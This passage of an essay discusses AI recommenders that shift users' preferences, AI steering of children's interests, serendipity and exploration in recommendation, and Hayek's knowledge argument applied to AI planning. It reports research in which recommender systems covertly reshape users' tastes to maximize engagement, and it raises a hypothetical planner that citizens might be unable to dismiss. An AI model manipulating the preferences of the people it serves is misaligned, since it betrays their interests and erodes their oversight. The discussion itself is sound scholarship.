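Pranks win by the largest margin when we judge by the taste they produced. But that doesn't mean we should always judge by her first taste. If the videos had been operas, she might on reflection have rated them 8 and been glad that something got her through three dull evenings, as good teachers often do for their students.

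Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied the problem with simulated users. These users' tastes drifted towards what they expected the system to offer, and some tastes made their choices more predictable and so easier to satisfy. One recommender looked only at the next choice, while another maximized engagement over the long run. A third also looked ahead, but its score counted how well its choices suited the users' initial tastes and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. These are the average total scores:

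| Taste used to judge | Next choice only | Long run | Long run, with other tastes counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taste the system produced | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial taste | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Taste with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run system scored best when judged by the tastes it had produced and worst when judged by the other two. When it also took the other tastes into account, its engagement fell by about two points, but its score on each of the other measures rose by more than five. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which the system would benefit from steering users' tastes, so these results show that the problem can arise but not how common it is on real platforms.

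Carroll, Foote and colleagues later looked for a standard that would always give the right answer, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but this turns him into a believer, and it gains 100 points for each one after that. From the third step, it has gained more than it lost by steering him. Judging everything by Bob's initial wishes would protect him. But if Bob had started out as a believer, the same rule would require the system to keep him one, and to pull him back if he ever stopped believing.

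They compared eight standards and found a flaw in each. Judging a system by people's final preferences leaves the system free to change those preferences. Limiting it to optimizing one step ahead doesn't remove the problem, because misleading titles win clicks at once and lose viewers' trust later. This was one reason YouTube explored optimizing over longer periods. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), it had moved from counting clicks to counting watch time around 2011 or 2012. The strictest standard allows only influence that every possible version of the person would rate at least as highly as having no system at all, which in Bob's case permits only doing nothing.

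Researchers have since proposed looser limits. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) would cap how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences away from the course those preferences would otherwise have taken. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns instead that an assistant that sticks to a person's past preferences will suit her less and less as she and her society change.

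Both problems are harder with children. A nine-year-old's love of dinosaurs is no guide to what she should watch at fifteen. It is also hard to say how her tastes would have developed without the system, because her parents, friends and television would have shaped them instead.

Reflective preferences look like the best standard, but clicks don't reveal them. *Recommended Selves* (2026) points out that a user may watch a video only because it caught her eye, and that her behaviour is a poor guide to which desires she wants to have. A system could ask her which ones she wants. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) draws on research in which people stated more stable preferences after thinking through the trade-offs. But Rahman and colleagues' experiment suggests that a chatbot that helps her reflect may also influence her answer. She would do well to think about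 it away from the system too, or with someone who has known her for years.

### A career that the parents chose

So far the system's score has come from the child's own reactions, but parents could give it a target instead. Suppose a couple want their son to become a doctor and set up the family's AI system accordingly. Without ever mentioning the plan, it sets his maths problems in hospitals, praises his biology homework a little more warmly than his cello playing, and suggests clubs where he will meet other children who like science. At seventeen he applies to medical school and thinks it was his own idea.

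A father who says at every dinner that he wants a doctor in the family would be tiresome, but his son could tell him to stop. The son cannot object to an AI system that steers him toward medicine without his knowledge. If he later discovers its settings, he can ask himself what he would otherwise have wanted, but like Habermas's tennis champion, he cannot redo his childhood.

Using an AI system to steer a child's interests is in one way worse than gene editing, because the system can adapt when the child resists. Habermas complained that a genetic program is mute, but that also means it can't respond to resistance. If parents edited a boy's genes to give him a surgeon's steady hands, he could still use them to play the cello. An AI system steering him toward medicine would detect that he was losing interest in biology and try something else. But his parents could see how much he loves the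 cello and change the system's settings, which they could not do with his genes.

A company could steer him in the same way towards its own aims. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this "preference laundering", because the system seems to serve the user's wishes while shaping them to fit its own objectives.

Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which Derek most wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that judged only by his original ambition would keep him writing poems even though it made him miserable. So if the boy had asked, at ten, for help in becoming a doctor, his request would justify some help, but the system should keep checking whether he still wants it. The boy's parents could also give the system a more modest aim, such as helping him find out whether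 he would like medicine. The system could then arrange for him to talk to a nurse and a surgeon, and tell him why.

### C. S. Lewis on power over later generations

The novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis saw a general danger in this kind of power long before gene editing or AI. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argued that humanity's power over nature is really a power that some people exercise over others "with Nature as its instrument". His argument goes roughly like this:

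1. Every new technology gives power to particular people, who can sell it to others or withhold it.
2. Some technologies, such as contraception and scientific education, give the living power over people who come later.
3. Later generations may inherit better machines, but earlier ones will have decided how they want to use them.
4. Eventually a few planners, whom he calls Conditioners, could decide what everyone after them will value.
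5. The Conditioners would have no values to guide them, because they would see all values as products they could make. They would follow whatever impulses they happened to have.

An obvious reply is that all education shapes people who didn't ask for it. Parents choose a child's language and often her religion, and a child whom nobody shaped would not learn to speak. Lewis answered that older teachers had much less power and passed on values they believed also bound themselves. He compared them to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the Conditioners to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

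The comparison is good, but it makes the past look better than it was. Some slaveholders in the American South had enslaved people taught a catechism of obedience that the slaveholders did not apply to themselves. The last step of Lewis's argument is also weak. A planner who doubts that values are objective can still care about children and want them to be kind, as many parents with the same doubts do.

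His point about concentrated power applies well to AI. Parents shape children in many different directions, and a child can compare her home with her friend's. If one company's AI tutor taught fifty million children, even a small bias would push all of them the same way. Competition might not solve this, since in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, chatbots from three different companies shifted people's values in nearly the same direction, although those values did not become measurably more alike.

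Later generations could retrain an AI system, unlike an edited gene, so Lewis's third step is less certain here. But they might not want to. Carroll and colleagues note that people whose preferences a system has locked in may ask it for more of the same.

### Better or worse than parents

AI could shape children better than parents do in some ways. A woman who fears failure has to work out from memory what her father did to cause it. An AI tutor could record what it encouraged in a child and why, and give her the record when she turned eighteen. Researchers could also randomly assign children to two versions of a tutor to see which made them more curious, which they can't do with parents. And a tutor has no unfulfilled ambitions to pursue through a child, though its owner may have revenue targets.

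Parents have other advantages. They love their daughter and have to live with the results of their mistakes. She also knows them well enough to discount what they say. She can tell when her father is pushing medicine again, but most of the people whose feeds Piccardi's team reordered didn't notice the change. A father's influence also usually fades as his daughter grows up, whereas a system that collects data about her may get better at influencing her every year.

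So AI shaping is likely to be better than a parent's when the child can see its aims, argue with it and stop using it without losing much, and when other people also help raise her. Gault reports that in the Gallup study, young people who had none of the kinds of friendship surveyed stood out for lacking a trusted adult outside the family. This is only a correlation, but such an adult could also help protect a child against hidden steering. For example, an aunt who remembers how much the boy loved the cello can ask him why he gave it up.

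## Chance discoveries and unchosen company under algorithmic selection

The boy did not choose his aunt, and a system that picked his company to suit his tastes might never have suggested her. People also owe a good deal to things they found while looking for something else. AI systems now select much of what people watch, read and buy, and they could make such discoveries rarer or be designed to produce more of them.

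### Accidents and the wit to use them

The English writer Horace Walpole coined the word "serendipity" in 1754. He had read a fairy tale about three princes of Serendip, an old name for Sri Lanka, who made discoveries "by accidents and sagacity, of things which they were not in quest of". Heinze (2005) quotes Walpole's example in a review of Robert Merton and Elinor Barber's history of the word. One prince notices that the grass has been eaten only on the left, which anyone could have seen, and works out that a mule blind in its right eye has come the same way.

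So serendipity is a valuable accident plus the sagacity to see its value. According to a review of the same book in American Scientist, some dictionaries left out the sagacity, which reduces serendipity to luck. When mould killed the bacteria on one of Alexander Fleming's plates, a less curious man might have washed the plate. In *Discovery Is Never by Chance*, André, schraefel and colleagues (2009) criticize software designers for a similar omission. The designers try to produce chance encounters, but an encounter is valuable only if somebody turns it into an insight.

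Engineers who build recommender systems need something they can measure. *Cube Interestingness* (2022) sets out the usual distinctions. An item is novel if the user didn't know it, and unexpected if it differs from what she thought the system would recommend. A serendipitous item is novel, surprising and also relevant to her. Diversity is a property of a whole list, and measures how much its items differ from each other. Randomness concerns only how the system picked an item. Suppose an app plays songs to a woman who mostly listens to folk:

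| Song | New to her? | Unexpected? | Does she like it? | Serendipitous? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her favourite folk singer's latest | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A lullaby her mother used to sing | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A death metal track | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A Georgian choral song | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers define serendipity in different ways. *Topic-Level Bayesian Surprise and Serendipity for Recommender Systems* (2023) mentions an investigation of eight competing definitions. According to *Limits to Surprise in Recommender Systems* (2018), the definition researchers usually cite includes the condition that the user might not have found the item otherwise.

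One simple formula, given in *Understand your Users* (2025), is

serendipity = unexpectedness × relevance

If both run from 0 to 1, the folk singer's latest song might score 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the death metal 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while the Georgian song scores 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Multiplying makes sense because it gives a low score to a song that is merely odd or merely pleasant. But the formula leaves out the listener's wit, as those dictionaries did. It also misses value that takes years to appear, since a system usually measures relevance by a rating or a click.

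### Playing a song at random

A recommendation system that shows only its best guesses gets no reactions to anything else. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a feedback loop in which the user chooses from what the system offers, the system learns from her choices, and the range of items it offers narrows. The remedy is exploration, which means sometimes showing an item whose appeal is uncertain. In the simplest version, epsilon-greedy, the system usually shows its best guess but sometimes shows a random item.

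Suppose the app plays the woman one song a day from one of twenty genres. Folk gives her 6 points of enjoyment and a random genre gives her 2 on average. Georgian choral singing would give her 9, but neither she nor the company knows this. If the app plays folk on 90% of days and a random genre on 10%, her daily average is

0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6

so exploration costs her 0.4 points a day. The chance that the app plays Georgian singing on a given day is 10% of one in twenty, or one in 200. On average she will wait 200 days for it and lose 80 points. After that, Georgian singing becomes the best guess, and her daily average is

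0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3

This is 2.3 points better than folk every day, so she recovers the 80 points in about 35 days.

A company that tested exploration for only four weeks would probably drop it, because 87% of listeners like her would not yet have heard the Georgian song. A listener who really does like folk best would lose 0.4 points a day and never get them back.

Large platforms try to waste fewer song recommendations. They can rank each item by a random draw from the range of scores it might plausibly deserve, so that an uncertain item sometimes comes first but a clearly poor one almost never does. To test exploration on a short-video platform with billions of users, Su and colleagues ran an experiment that reserved slots for new and little-watched videos. They split both the users and the videos into test and comparison groups, because a video that became popular among the test users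 would otherwise have reached the comparison users too. Over three months, about 50% more videos in the test group than in the comparison group passed 10,000 positive reactions, and the difference was about the same at 10 million.

When researchers instead hid part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks, fewer users were satisfied, and the loss grew with time. Satisfaction was measured by a model's predictions of users' survey answers, which are weaker evidence than the answers themselves. Much of the benefit of showing people new videos also goes to other viewers. Someone who watches a dull new video gains little herself, but her reaction helps the system avoid recommending it to the next person.

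*PIE* (2023) isolates the short-term cost. When a platform showed people exploratory videos without learning from their reactions, engagement fell by 0.53%.

### What a strike taught commuters

People explore too little on their own as well. On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular commuters before and after the strike. Among those who had made exactly the same morning journey every day before it, the share who ended up on a different route was about 5 percentage points higher for people whom the strike had forced off their usual one. The old route was open again, so they presumably preferred the new one.

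The commuters also had to use some judgment. One alternated between the old and new routes for a few days, apparently comparing them, before settling on the new one. The effect was stronger where the Underground map distorts distances most, which suggests that people had stayed on poor routes because they didn't know about better ones.

The strike added about 4.5 minutes to each journey, or 18 minutes over two days of commuting both ways. Afterwards, commuters who had changed route during the strike saved an average of 20 seconds a journey compared with the others, so they would make up the lost time in 27 working days. But about 95% of them found nothing better and only lost time. If the whole saving came from the remaining 5%, they saved an average of nearly seven minutes each on a journey that typically took 32, which seems a lot. The records also stop six working days after the strike,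 so to estimate the long-term benefit, Larcom and colleagues had to assume that the savings would last.

In the version published in 2017, Larcom and colleagues conclude that the trouble of searching can't by itself explain why people hadn't experimented before. A good journey planner could have told many of them about the faster route without a strike. It would have been less help to the man who took a boat to work, because a planner that minimizes travel time would suggest the river only if it were the fastest route. He told the BBC that it was "a great journey" and thought he would take the boat home too.

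### Roommates and football teams

Most students who can choose a roommate choose someone like themselves. *Testing Intergroup Contact Theory Through a Natural Experiment* (2024) reports that American students tended to segregate themselves by race, and that assigning roommates at random gave more of them a roommate of another race. Students with a roommate of another race had more friends of other races than students with a roommate of their own race, and were no less happy with the roommate relationship.

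Earlier results are less encouraging. Boisjoly, Duncan and colleagues (2006), in *Empathy or Antipathy?*, found that white students who happened to get a Black roommate were more likely to support affirmative action and said they felt more comfortable with minorities, but warned that their samples were too small to be definitive. J-PAL's *Peer Effects, Diversity, and College Roommates in the United States* adds that interracial friendships appeared unchanged. *Studies Show Minimal Socialization Boost for Interracial Dorm Roommates* (Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, 2017) describes a 2008 study in which white first-year students with a randomly assigned Black roommate were less satisfied and less comfortable than those with a white one.

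*Interracial Friendships in College*, by Camargo, Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner, found that friendships at one college were heavily sorted by race, even though randomly assigned roommates of different races became friends as readily as those of the same race. If a system matched roommates by predicted compatibility and based its predictions on the friendships students chose for themselves, it would wrongly predict that students of different races were less compatible. It could correct this error only with data on pairs that nobody had chosen for their similarity, such as randomly assigned roommates.

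The most careful test took place in northern Iraq, among Christians who had fled from the Islamic State (ISIS). Many of them believed that their Muslim neighbours had helped the attackers. Salma Mousa (2020), in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, invited Christian amateur football teams to play in a two-month league and gave each team extra players. Chance decided whether a team got Muslims or more Christians. The table shows how much more likely the Christians with Muslim teammates were to do each thing:

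| Behaviour | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| Not minding a mixed team next season | 13 percentage points |
| Voting for a Muslim on another team to win a sportsmanship prize | 26 points |
| Training with Muslims six months later | 49 points |
| Attending a mixed dinner | No detectable effect |
| Using a restaurant voucher in mostly Muslim Mosul | No detectable effect |

The Christian players became friendlier to Muslims in football but not, as far as Mousa could tell, to Muslim strangers elsewhere, and they did not feel more comfortable about having Muslim neighbours. The assignment was random, but most other conditions in the league were planned. Teammates had a common goal and played for roughly equal amounts of time, and Muslims made up only about a quarter of each mixed squad so that the Christians would feel comfortable. Mousa cites other studies in which people saw members of another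 group without talking to them and became more prejudiced. Unchosen company seems to do the most good when someone plans the conditions carefully.

### Do recommenders narrow what people watch?

Recommendations can widen each person's range while concentrating the group's choices on the same items. For example, four friends might each listen only to a different local band until an app adds the same global star to all their playlists. Each friend now hears two acts instead of one, but half of the group's listening goes to the star. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reviews research that has found this pattern, along with large experiments on news and politics that reach opposite conclusions.

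The best recent data come from Netflix. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment with about 8.5 million subscribers in early 2025. Some subscribers kept a frozen version of the recommender for 60 days while the others got every improvement. The improvements moved viewing from the most popular 5% of titles to moderately popular ones, lowered a standard index of concentration by 1.2%, and slightly increased total viewing. The less popular half of the catalogue barely gained, because it generates too little data for the system to predict who would like it.

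All the researchers worked for Netflix, and they compared a good recommender with a slightly better one rather than with having none. An earlier paper from much the same team, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025), modelled bigger changes. In its model, showing everyone the most popular titles would cut engagement by 12% and make viewing much less diverse. Fully random recommendations would cut engagement by 16% and hardly increase diversity, perhaps because people would ignore them and search for something they already knew.

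Giving people control has mixed results too. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) describes a news recommender that showed users its estimate of their political leanings and let them adjust it. This helped people notice they were in a bubble. Many then moved their news towards the centre, but the articles they saw became less politically diverse, and some users made their news more extreme.

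### Stories written with AI

Generative AI can make works more alike before anyone recommends them. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) asked people to write very short stories and to invent explanations for odd events, such as stars vanishing one by one. People working alone suggested that aliens were draining the stars, or that the world was an illusion and its artist was erasing them. Three sample answers from an AI model all attributed the disappearances to some kind of sheet or wave of dark matter.

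Raters judged the work better when AI had helped, but it became more alike as more people used the same model. Nguyen and colleagues measure collective diversity as the average difference between two works picked at random. If a share x of people use AI, it is

D(x) = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × M

where H is the average difference between two works by people alone, A between two made with AI, and M between one of each. To see what this implies, suppose that H and M are both 0.6 and A is 0.3. When half the population uses AI, diversity has fallen only from 0.6 to 0.525. When everyone does, it is 0.3. The second half of the adopters cause three times as much loss as the first, so an early survey could make the problem look minor.

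No single user has much reason to avoid using AI, since it improves her own story and readers of that story lose nothing. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three earlier studies in which essays by people added two to eight times as much to collective diversity as essays by GPT-4. Switching to another company's model may not help much, because *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) reports that different models also converge on similar answers. Still, Nguyen and colleagues found that using varied models and having more back-and-forth with the AI preserved some of the diversity. The loss therefore depends partly on how people use AI, and much of it comes from copying the first answer.

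### Agents that shop

Personal AI agents that shop and book for their users remove the browsing that leads to many chance discoveries. A woman who walks into town for a stapler may come home with a box of watercolours, but an agent sent for a stapler will buy only the stapler. Agents may also make purchases more uniform.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a simulated shop in which agents concentrated their purchases on a few products. A product's position on the page strongly affected whether they bought it, and different models favoured different positions. Sellers could also exploit the agents by having another AI rewrite a product's description, which raised the product's market share by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, also found that prices, ratings and psychological nudges swayed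 agents substantially.

Human shoppers have biases too, but these vary from person to person. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) emphasizes that AI agents make the same mistakes consistently. It cites an experiment in which agents tended to take the first offer, so sellers gained 10 to 30 times as much advantage from answering quickly as from offering better quality. Newer agents may choose better, but even a perfect one would buy only the stapler unless its user had asked for a surprise.

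### Can anyone schedule an accident?

Nieman Lab (2014), discussing digital tools that imitate wandering through library stacks, asked whether a find is still serendipitous if somebody engineered it. It can be, as long as they planned only the setting and not the find itself. Librarians put books on related subjects side by side, but they don't plan which one a particular reader will discover. A reader who comes for a book on bees and leaves with one on medieval candles has still made a chance discovery.

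A recommender can plan a particular find. If the app plays the Georgian song because a model predicts that the woman will love it, the song is unbidden only from her point of view. The prediction also replaces her sagacity, since the song was chosen for its value to her before she heard it. The find has very little of what Walpole meant by serendipity, even though the song gets a high serendipity score. The crude random slot comes closer, because nobody had predicted that she would like what it played.

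A system can schedule a song to surprise a listener, but it can't schedule what she makes of it, so she can still contribute something that nobody foresaw. If she composes music and hears in the song's harmonies how to finish a piece she has been stuck on for months, that discovery is hers, whoever or whatever chose the song.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wants more such surprises, for political reasons. *The architecture of serendipity* (Zuckerman, 2008) reports on a discussion in which Sunstein worried that digital media let people insulate themselves from opposing views. He developed the argument in his 2017 book *#Republic*, and in an interview published by Harvard Law School he called for restoring serendipity online as a condition of healthy democracy. According to a review quoted in *Also see Cass Sunstein on the echo chamber* (pbokelly, 2017), he argues that citizens need to meet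 ideas they would not have chosen, as when someone walking down a street comes across a protest, because such encounters guard against extremism and give people information in common.

This is a good reason to design for chance, but for a different kind of chance from the one engineers measure. A nurses' protest may annoy a passer-by in a hurry, but she still learns from it that the nurses are angry. A system that equates relevance with enjoyment would score that encounter near zero. The Iraqi experiment also suggests that Sunstein may expect too much from brief encounters, since Mousa's players spent two months working towards a common goal.

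The main objection to arranged accidents is that they serve the arranger's aims. Even the exploration slots that Su and colleagues tested showed only new or little-watched videos that resembled what the user had already watched. The platform's aim was to build a larger stock of successful videos.

An arrangement can have an aim without being suspect. Mousa had an aim too, but she told the players that the league was meant to build community and that their new teammates might not be Christian, and they could have declined. A platform could be equally open and let users decide how often it surprises them and how wide a selection it draws from.

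The platform would still decide which surprises to arrange. According to Aridor and colleagues, Netflix's recommender optimizes for signals, such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, that predict whether subscribers will stay. A documentary about singing that led a viewer to cancel her subscription and join a choir might be the best surprise of her year, but it would lose Netflix a customer. On a street, by contrast, buskers, shopkeepers and protesters put things in her way for their own reasons, and none of them decides everything she comes across.

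## Planned and unplanned social order

A shopping street has an order even though nobody plans it as a whole. The bakeries usually have bread, and the buskers spread out because two of them can't play on the same corner. A spontaneous order is a social pattern like this one, which results from many people's actions without anyone planning it. Hayek thought such orders use more knowledge than any planner could gather. If AI systems could gather that knowledge, someone might run an economy the way a platform now runs a feed.

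### Hayek's argument about knowledge

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, was answering economists such as Oskar Lange, who held that a well-informed planning board could direct an economy efficiently. Hayek pointed out that everybody in an economy plans. The dispute is about whether one authority should plan for all of them or whether they should plan separately. With a step that he added later, his argument runs as follows:

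1. Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places. A shipper can earn his living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty.
2. Some of this knowledge can't go into a report. Statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter to a decision. People also know things they can't put into words, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi later called tacit knowledge.
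3. Circumstances change daily, so the "man on the spot" has to decide for himself. A central board would take too long to collect the facts and issue orders.
4. He also has to fit his decisions to those of strangers. He can learn enough about their needs from prices.
5. Some of the knowledge doesn't exist until people compete.

Hayek illustrates the fourth step with tin. Suppose canners use 40 tonnes a month and solder makers use 60, at $20 a kilo. Then a mine closes and only 70 tonnes are left. The canners would switch to glass jars if tin cost more than $24 a kilo, while the solder makers would pay up to $60. Buyers bid the price up to about $24, and the canners give up 30 tonnes. None of them needs to know that a mine has closed. A planner could reach the same result, but only by finding out what every firm could use instead of tin, and each firm would have a reason to exaggerate its need.

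Hayek admits that it is "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the information to find the solution. So his claim is about what planners can do in practice, and a new technology could overturn it.

The fifth step comes from a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002). Alex Chalmers gives a good example in Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* (2026). Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. Customers could hardly have told the surveyors they wanted one, because seeing the product was part of what made them want it.

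Hayek extended the argument beyond prices in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). He writes, in a passage reprinted as FEE's *The Case for Freedom* (1960), that civilization depends on "a maximum of opportunity for accidents to happen". He imagines a society that allows only actions recommended by the best available knowledge. Such a society might eventually avoid every failure, but it would stagnate because nothing would happen that anyone could learn from.

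### Designing a society or filtering many attempts

Nozick applied similar reasoning to whole communities in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He contrasts design, which works out what the best society would be like and builds it, with filtering, which starts with many candidates and eliminates those that fail. He asks us to picture cavemen devising the best possible society for all time, and wonders whether our reasons for smiling at them also apply to us.

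Nozick calls his own proposal a framework for utopia. People may found communities under almost any rules, including rules against private property, as long as members can leave. The framework works as a filter, because a community that nobody wants to live in will empty. Nozick doesn't have to know which communities will survive, and he doubts that one kind of life would suit everyone.

How well a filter works depends on the candidates it starts with and the test it applies. Nozick's test is whether people leave, which works badly for anyone who can't afford to move or has never heard of an alternative. Nozick saw that children are a particular problem, since a community could raise them to know no other way of life.

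### What AI does to each step

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that advanced AI undermines the first three steps. A shopkeeper used to know better than a distant executive which customer always bought peppermint ice cream, but now Walmart's headquarters can work it out from sales data. They argue that AI can also capture tacit knowledge by learning from recordings of skilled people at work.

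Chalmers accepts that self-driving cars now do what Polanyi thought nobody could teach from theory. But he doubts that a system could replace a bank manager who senses that something is wrong with a borrower, because she interprets what she sees through years of experience in her community. I don't find this convincing, because a bank mainly needs to predict which loans will fail, and a system could do that without sensing anything the way she does.

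A bigger difficulty is that a borrower who knows what the system looks for can fake it. Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, compare this to motorists who put mannequins in the passenger seat to use carpool lanes. They expect managers in a planned economy to fake production reports in the same way, because influencing the planner would be one of the few ways left to get ahead. Better sensors would help, but people would keep looking for new ways to cheat.

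Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a mathematical model for the limit on how much a planner can process. Suppose a company has N cafés and its headquarters can process information about K of them at once. Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a local manager's extra effort. Let α be the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that she could still produce without headquarters. If all the managers are alike and headquarters can obtain their knowledge, central ownership is more efficient whenever

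λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, a headquarters that can handle only 20 cafés needs coordination to multiply the value of effort by 6. If AI lets it handle all 100, a factor of 1.2 is enough. But if the managers' knowledge can't be transferred, then in the model, it is better for them to own their cafés.

Some companies removed local discretion long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. These companies show that central planning can work on a large scale, but they plan inside a market. Unlike a planner for the whole economy, they can look up what flour costs, and their customers can go elsewhere if the plans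 are bad.

AI could also spread decisions out. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that headquarters hold a lot of tacit knowledge about things like marketing and supply chains. If AI made that knowledge available to a restaurant owner, she might no longer need to join a franchise. Which way the knowledge flows will depend partly on what the best systems cost and who has access to them.

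The step about prices becomes more complicated when AI agents buy and sell. In a 2025 essay on a University at Buffalo website, Robson and Tosi argue that a planning AI would have to model the behaviour of other AIs. If those AIs were also modelling the planner, it would have to predict their predictions of its own behaviour. This is a serious problem if the agents are independent, but a government that controlled them could simply instruct them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give other reasons why even an economy run entirely by AI might stay partly decentralized. Signals take time to travel, and no contract between machines could cover every event.

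An economy of agents could also have planned rules without a planned outcome. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggested in 2025 that agents could bid for resources in auctions, with each person's agent starting with the same budget. The designers would choose the budgets and the rules, but not who ends up with what. This is close to what Hayek wanted from law, although he would probably have objected to the equal budgets.

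The last step, about competition, is the strongest. Gmeiner and Harper report that about 40% of new consumer products fail and that only half of the American businesses founded in 2012 lasted five years. A planner might try to prevent this waste, but if it had trusted Sony's surveys, it would also have prevented the Walkman. Gmeiner and Harper warn that a system built to keep an economy on plan would flag an entrepreneur as an anomaly, and officials would then stop her.

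*How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025) finds a similar pattern in economic history. Coordinated economies in postwar Europe and Japan were good at improving known products and catching up with the leaders, but they struggled when computers made the future hard to predict. Frey adds that a language model trained in 1633 would have defended the view that the sun goes round the earth. That example underrates AI, which has already found things no one had written down, such as the structures of many proteins. But no system can determine from existing data how people will respond to something they have never seen.

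A planner could get round this by running trials. It could set aside part of its budget for projects that its own forecasts reject, just as the music app sometimes plays a random song. This would be a filter of the kind Nozick recommends. Hayek's argument therefore rules out planning without experiments, but not all AI planning. It also leaves a worry about who judges the results. Morita needed the backing of only one company, and if Sony had refused, a rival could have tried the idea. If one system decided which trials continued, a mistake in its test would affect them all.

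### If the planner did better

In these texts, Hayek defends unplanned order mostly for its results. His defence falls under the argument from planners' ignorance, one of the reasons considered earlier for valuing what nobody planned. He says that if people were omniscient and knew even their future desires, "there would be little case for liberty".

A post on Econlib (2017) objects that he concedes too much, because a government that knew exactly what people wanted might still not give it to them. Gmeiner and Harper have a similar worry about programmers, whose explanations elected officials would have to take on trust. These are good reasons to distrust a real planner, but they are still about results. Suppose an AI planner had all the knowledge it needed and served people faithfully, and that after fifty years they were healthier, richer and more satisfied than people anywhere else. Would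 they have any reason left to refuse it?

One possible reason is self-government. The Filipino politician Manuel Quezon said that he would rather have a government run like hell by Filipinos than one run like heaven by Americans. He added that Filipinos could always change a bad government of their own. Self-government is thus partly a safeguard in case a good government turns bad. But that isn't its only value, because a forty-year-old whose parents still manage her money can reasonably object even if they manage it better than she would. Habermas's designed daughter has a similar complaint about the people who made decisions for her.

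This is a reason to reject a planner that people can't control, but not a reason to prefer unplanned order. Nobody votes on the price of tin, and a town that loses its only factory because world prices have changed hasn't governed itself either. Citizens could also vote to adopt the AI planner and keep the right to dismiss it.

They might find that right hard to use. In Cosmos Institute's *Will AI Enhance Human Freedom and Happiness?*, Brendan McCord recalls Alexis de Tocqueville's warning that people may welcome a state that relieves them of "the pain of thinking", and slowly come to depend on it. After fifty years, few citizens might know how to run a power grid or draw up a budget. To remain able to dismiss the system, they would have to keep making some decisions themselves, including some that the system would make better.

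A second reason is that people have different aims. "Better on every measure" assumes somebody has chosen the measures. Gmeiner and Harper consider a cancer drug that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and extends a dying patient's life by two or three months. A planner that aims to preserve life will provide it. One that aims for the greatest improvement in health per dollar will treat other people instead. More information can't settle which aim is right, and a market doesn't settle it either, since it gives the drug to whoever can pay.

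People's aims also change. Hayek thought that new aims usually start with a few people and spread, and that we often can't tell what a later generation will find good or beautiful. A planner that perfectly served the aims of British voters in 1850, all of them men, would have had little reason to give women the vote. It could update its aims later, but it would learn of new ones only if some people were free to live in ways that scored badly by the old ones. This reason for leaving people free applies however capable the planner is, because it concerns what counts as doing better.

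Giftedness gives citizens little reason to refuse an all-knowing planner. Hayek sounds like Sandel when he remarks that our dependence on accidents may be "humiliating to human pride", but he recommends humility because we know so little, so an all-knowing planner would not need it. Sandel's humility doesn't depend on ignorance, and he could still object to the planner's drive to mastery. But the citizens would have done no more to earn their planned prosperity than people now do to earn the language they speak, and they could be just as grateful for it. Self-government and the variety of their aims give them better reasons to refuse, though both would allow a good deal of planning as long as citizens could change the plan and live outside it.

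### Why the absence of a plan is not enough for Sandel

Nozick introduced the genetic supermarket in a footnote to his discussion of designing and filtering. He thought biologists who wanted to specify the best type of person were making the designer's mistake. In the supermarket, each couple would instead order the traits they wanted in a child, within moral limits.

Sandel rejects the supermarket because each couple would still be designing a child. He compared the eugenic sperm bank with the commercial one to make this point. For him, mastery is a relation between parents and their own child, and it doesn't matter whether anyone coordinates the parents. Hayek's texts don't discuss designing children, but his reasoning has clear implications:

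| Who settles children's traits? | On Hayek's reasoning | On Sandel's reasoning |
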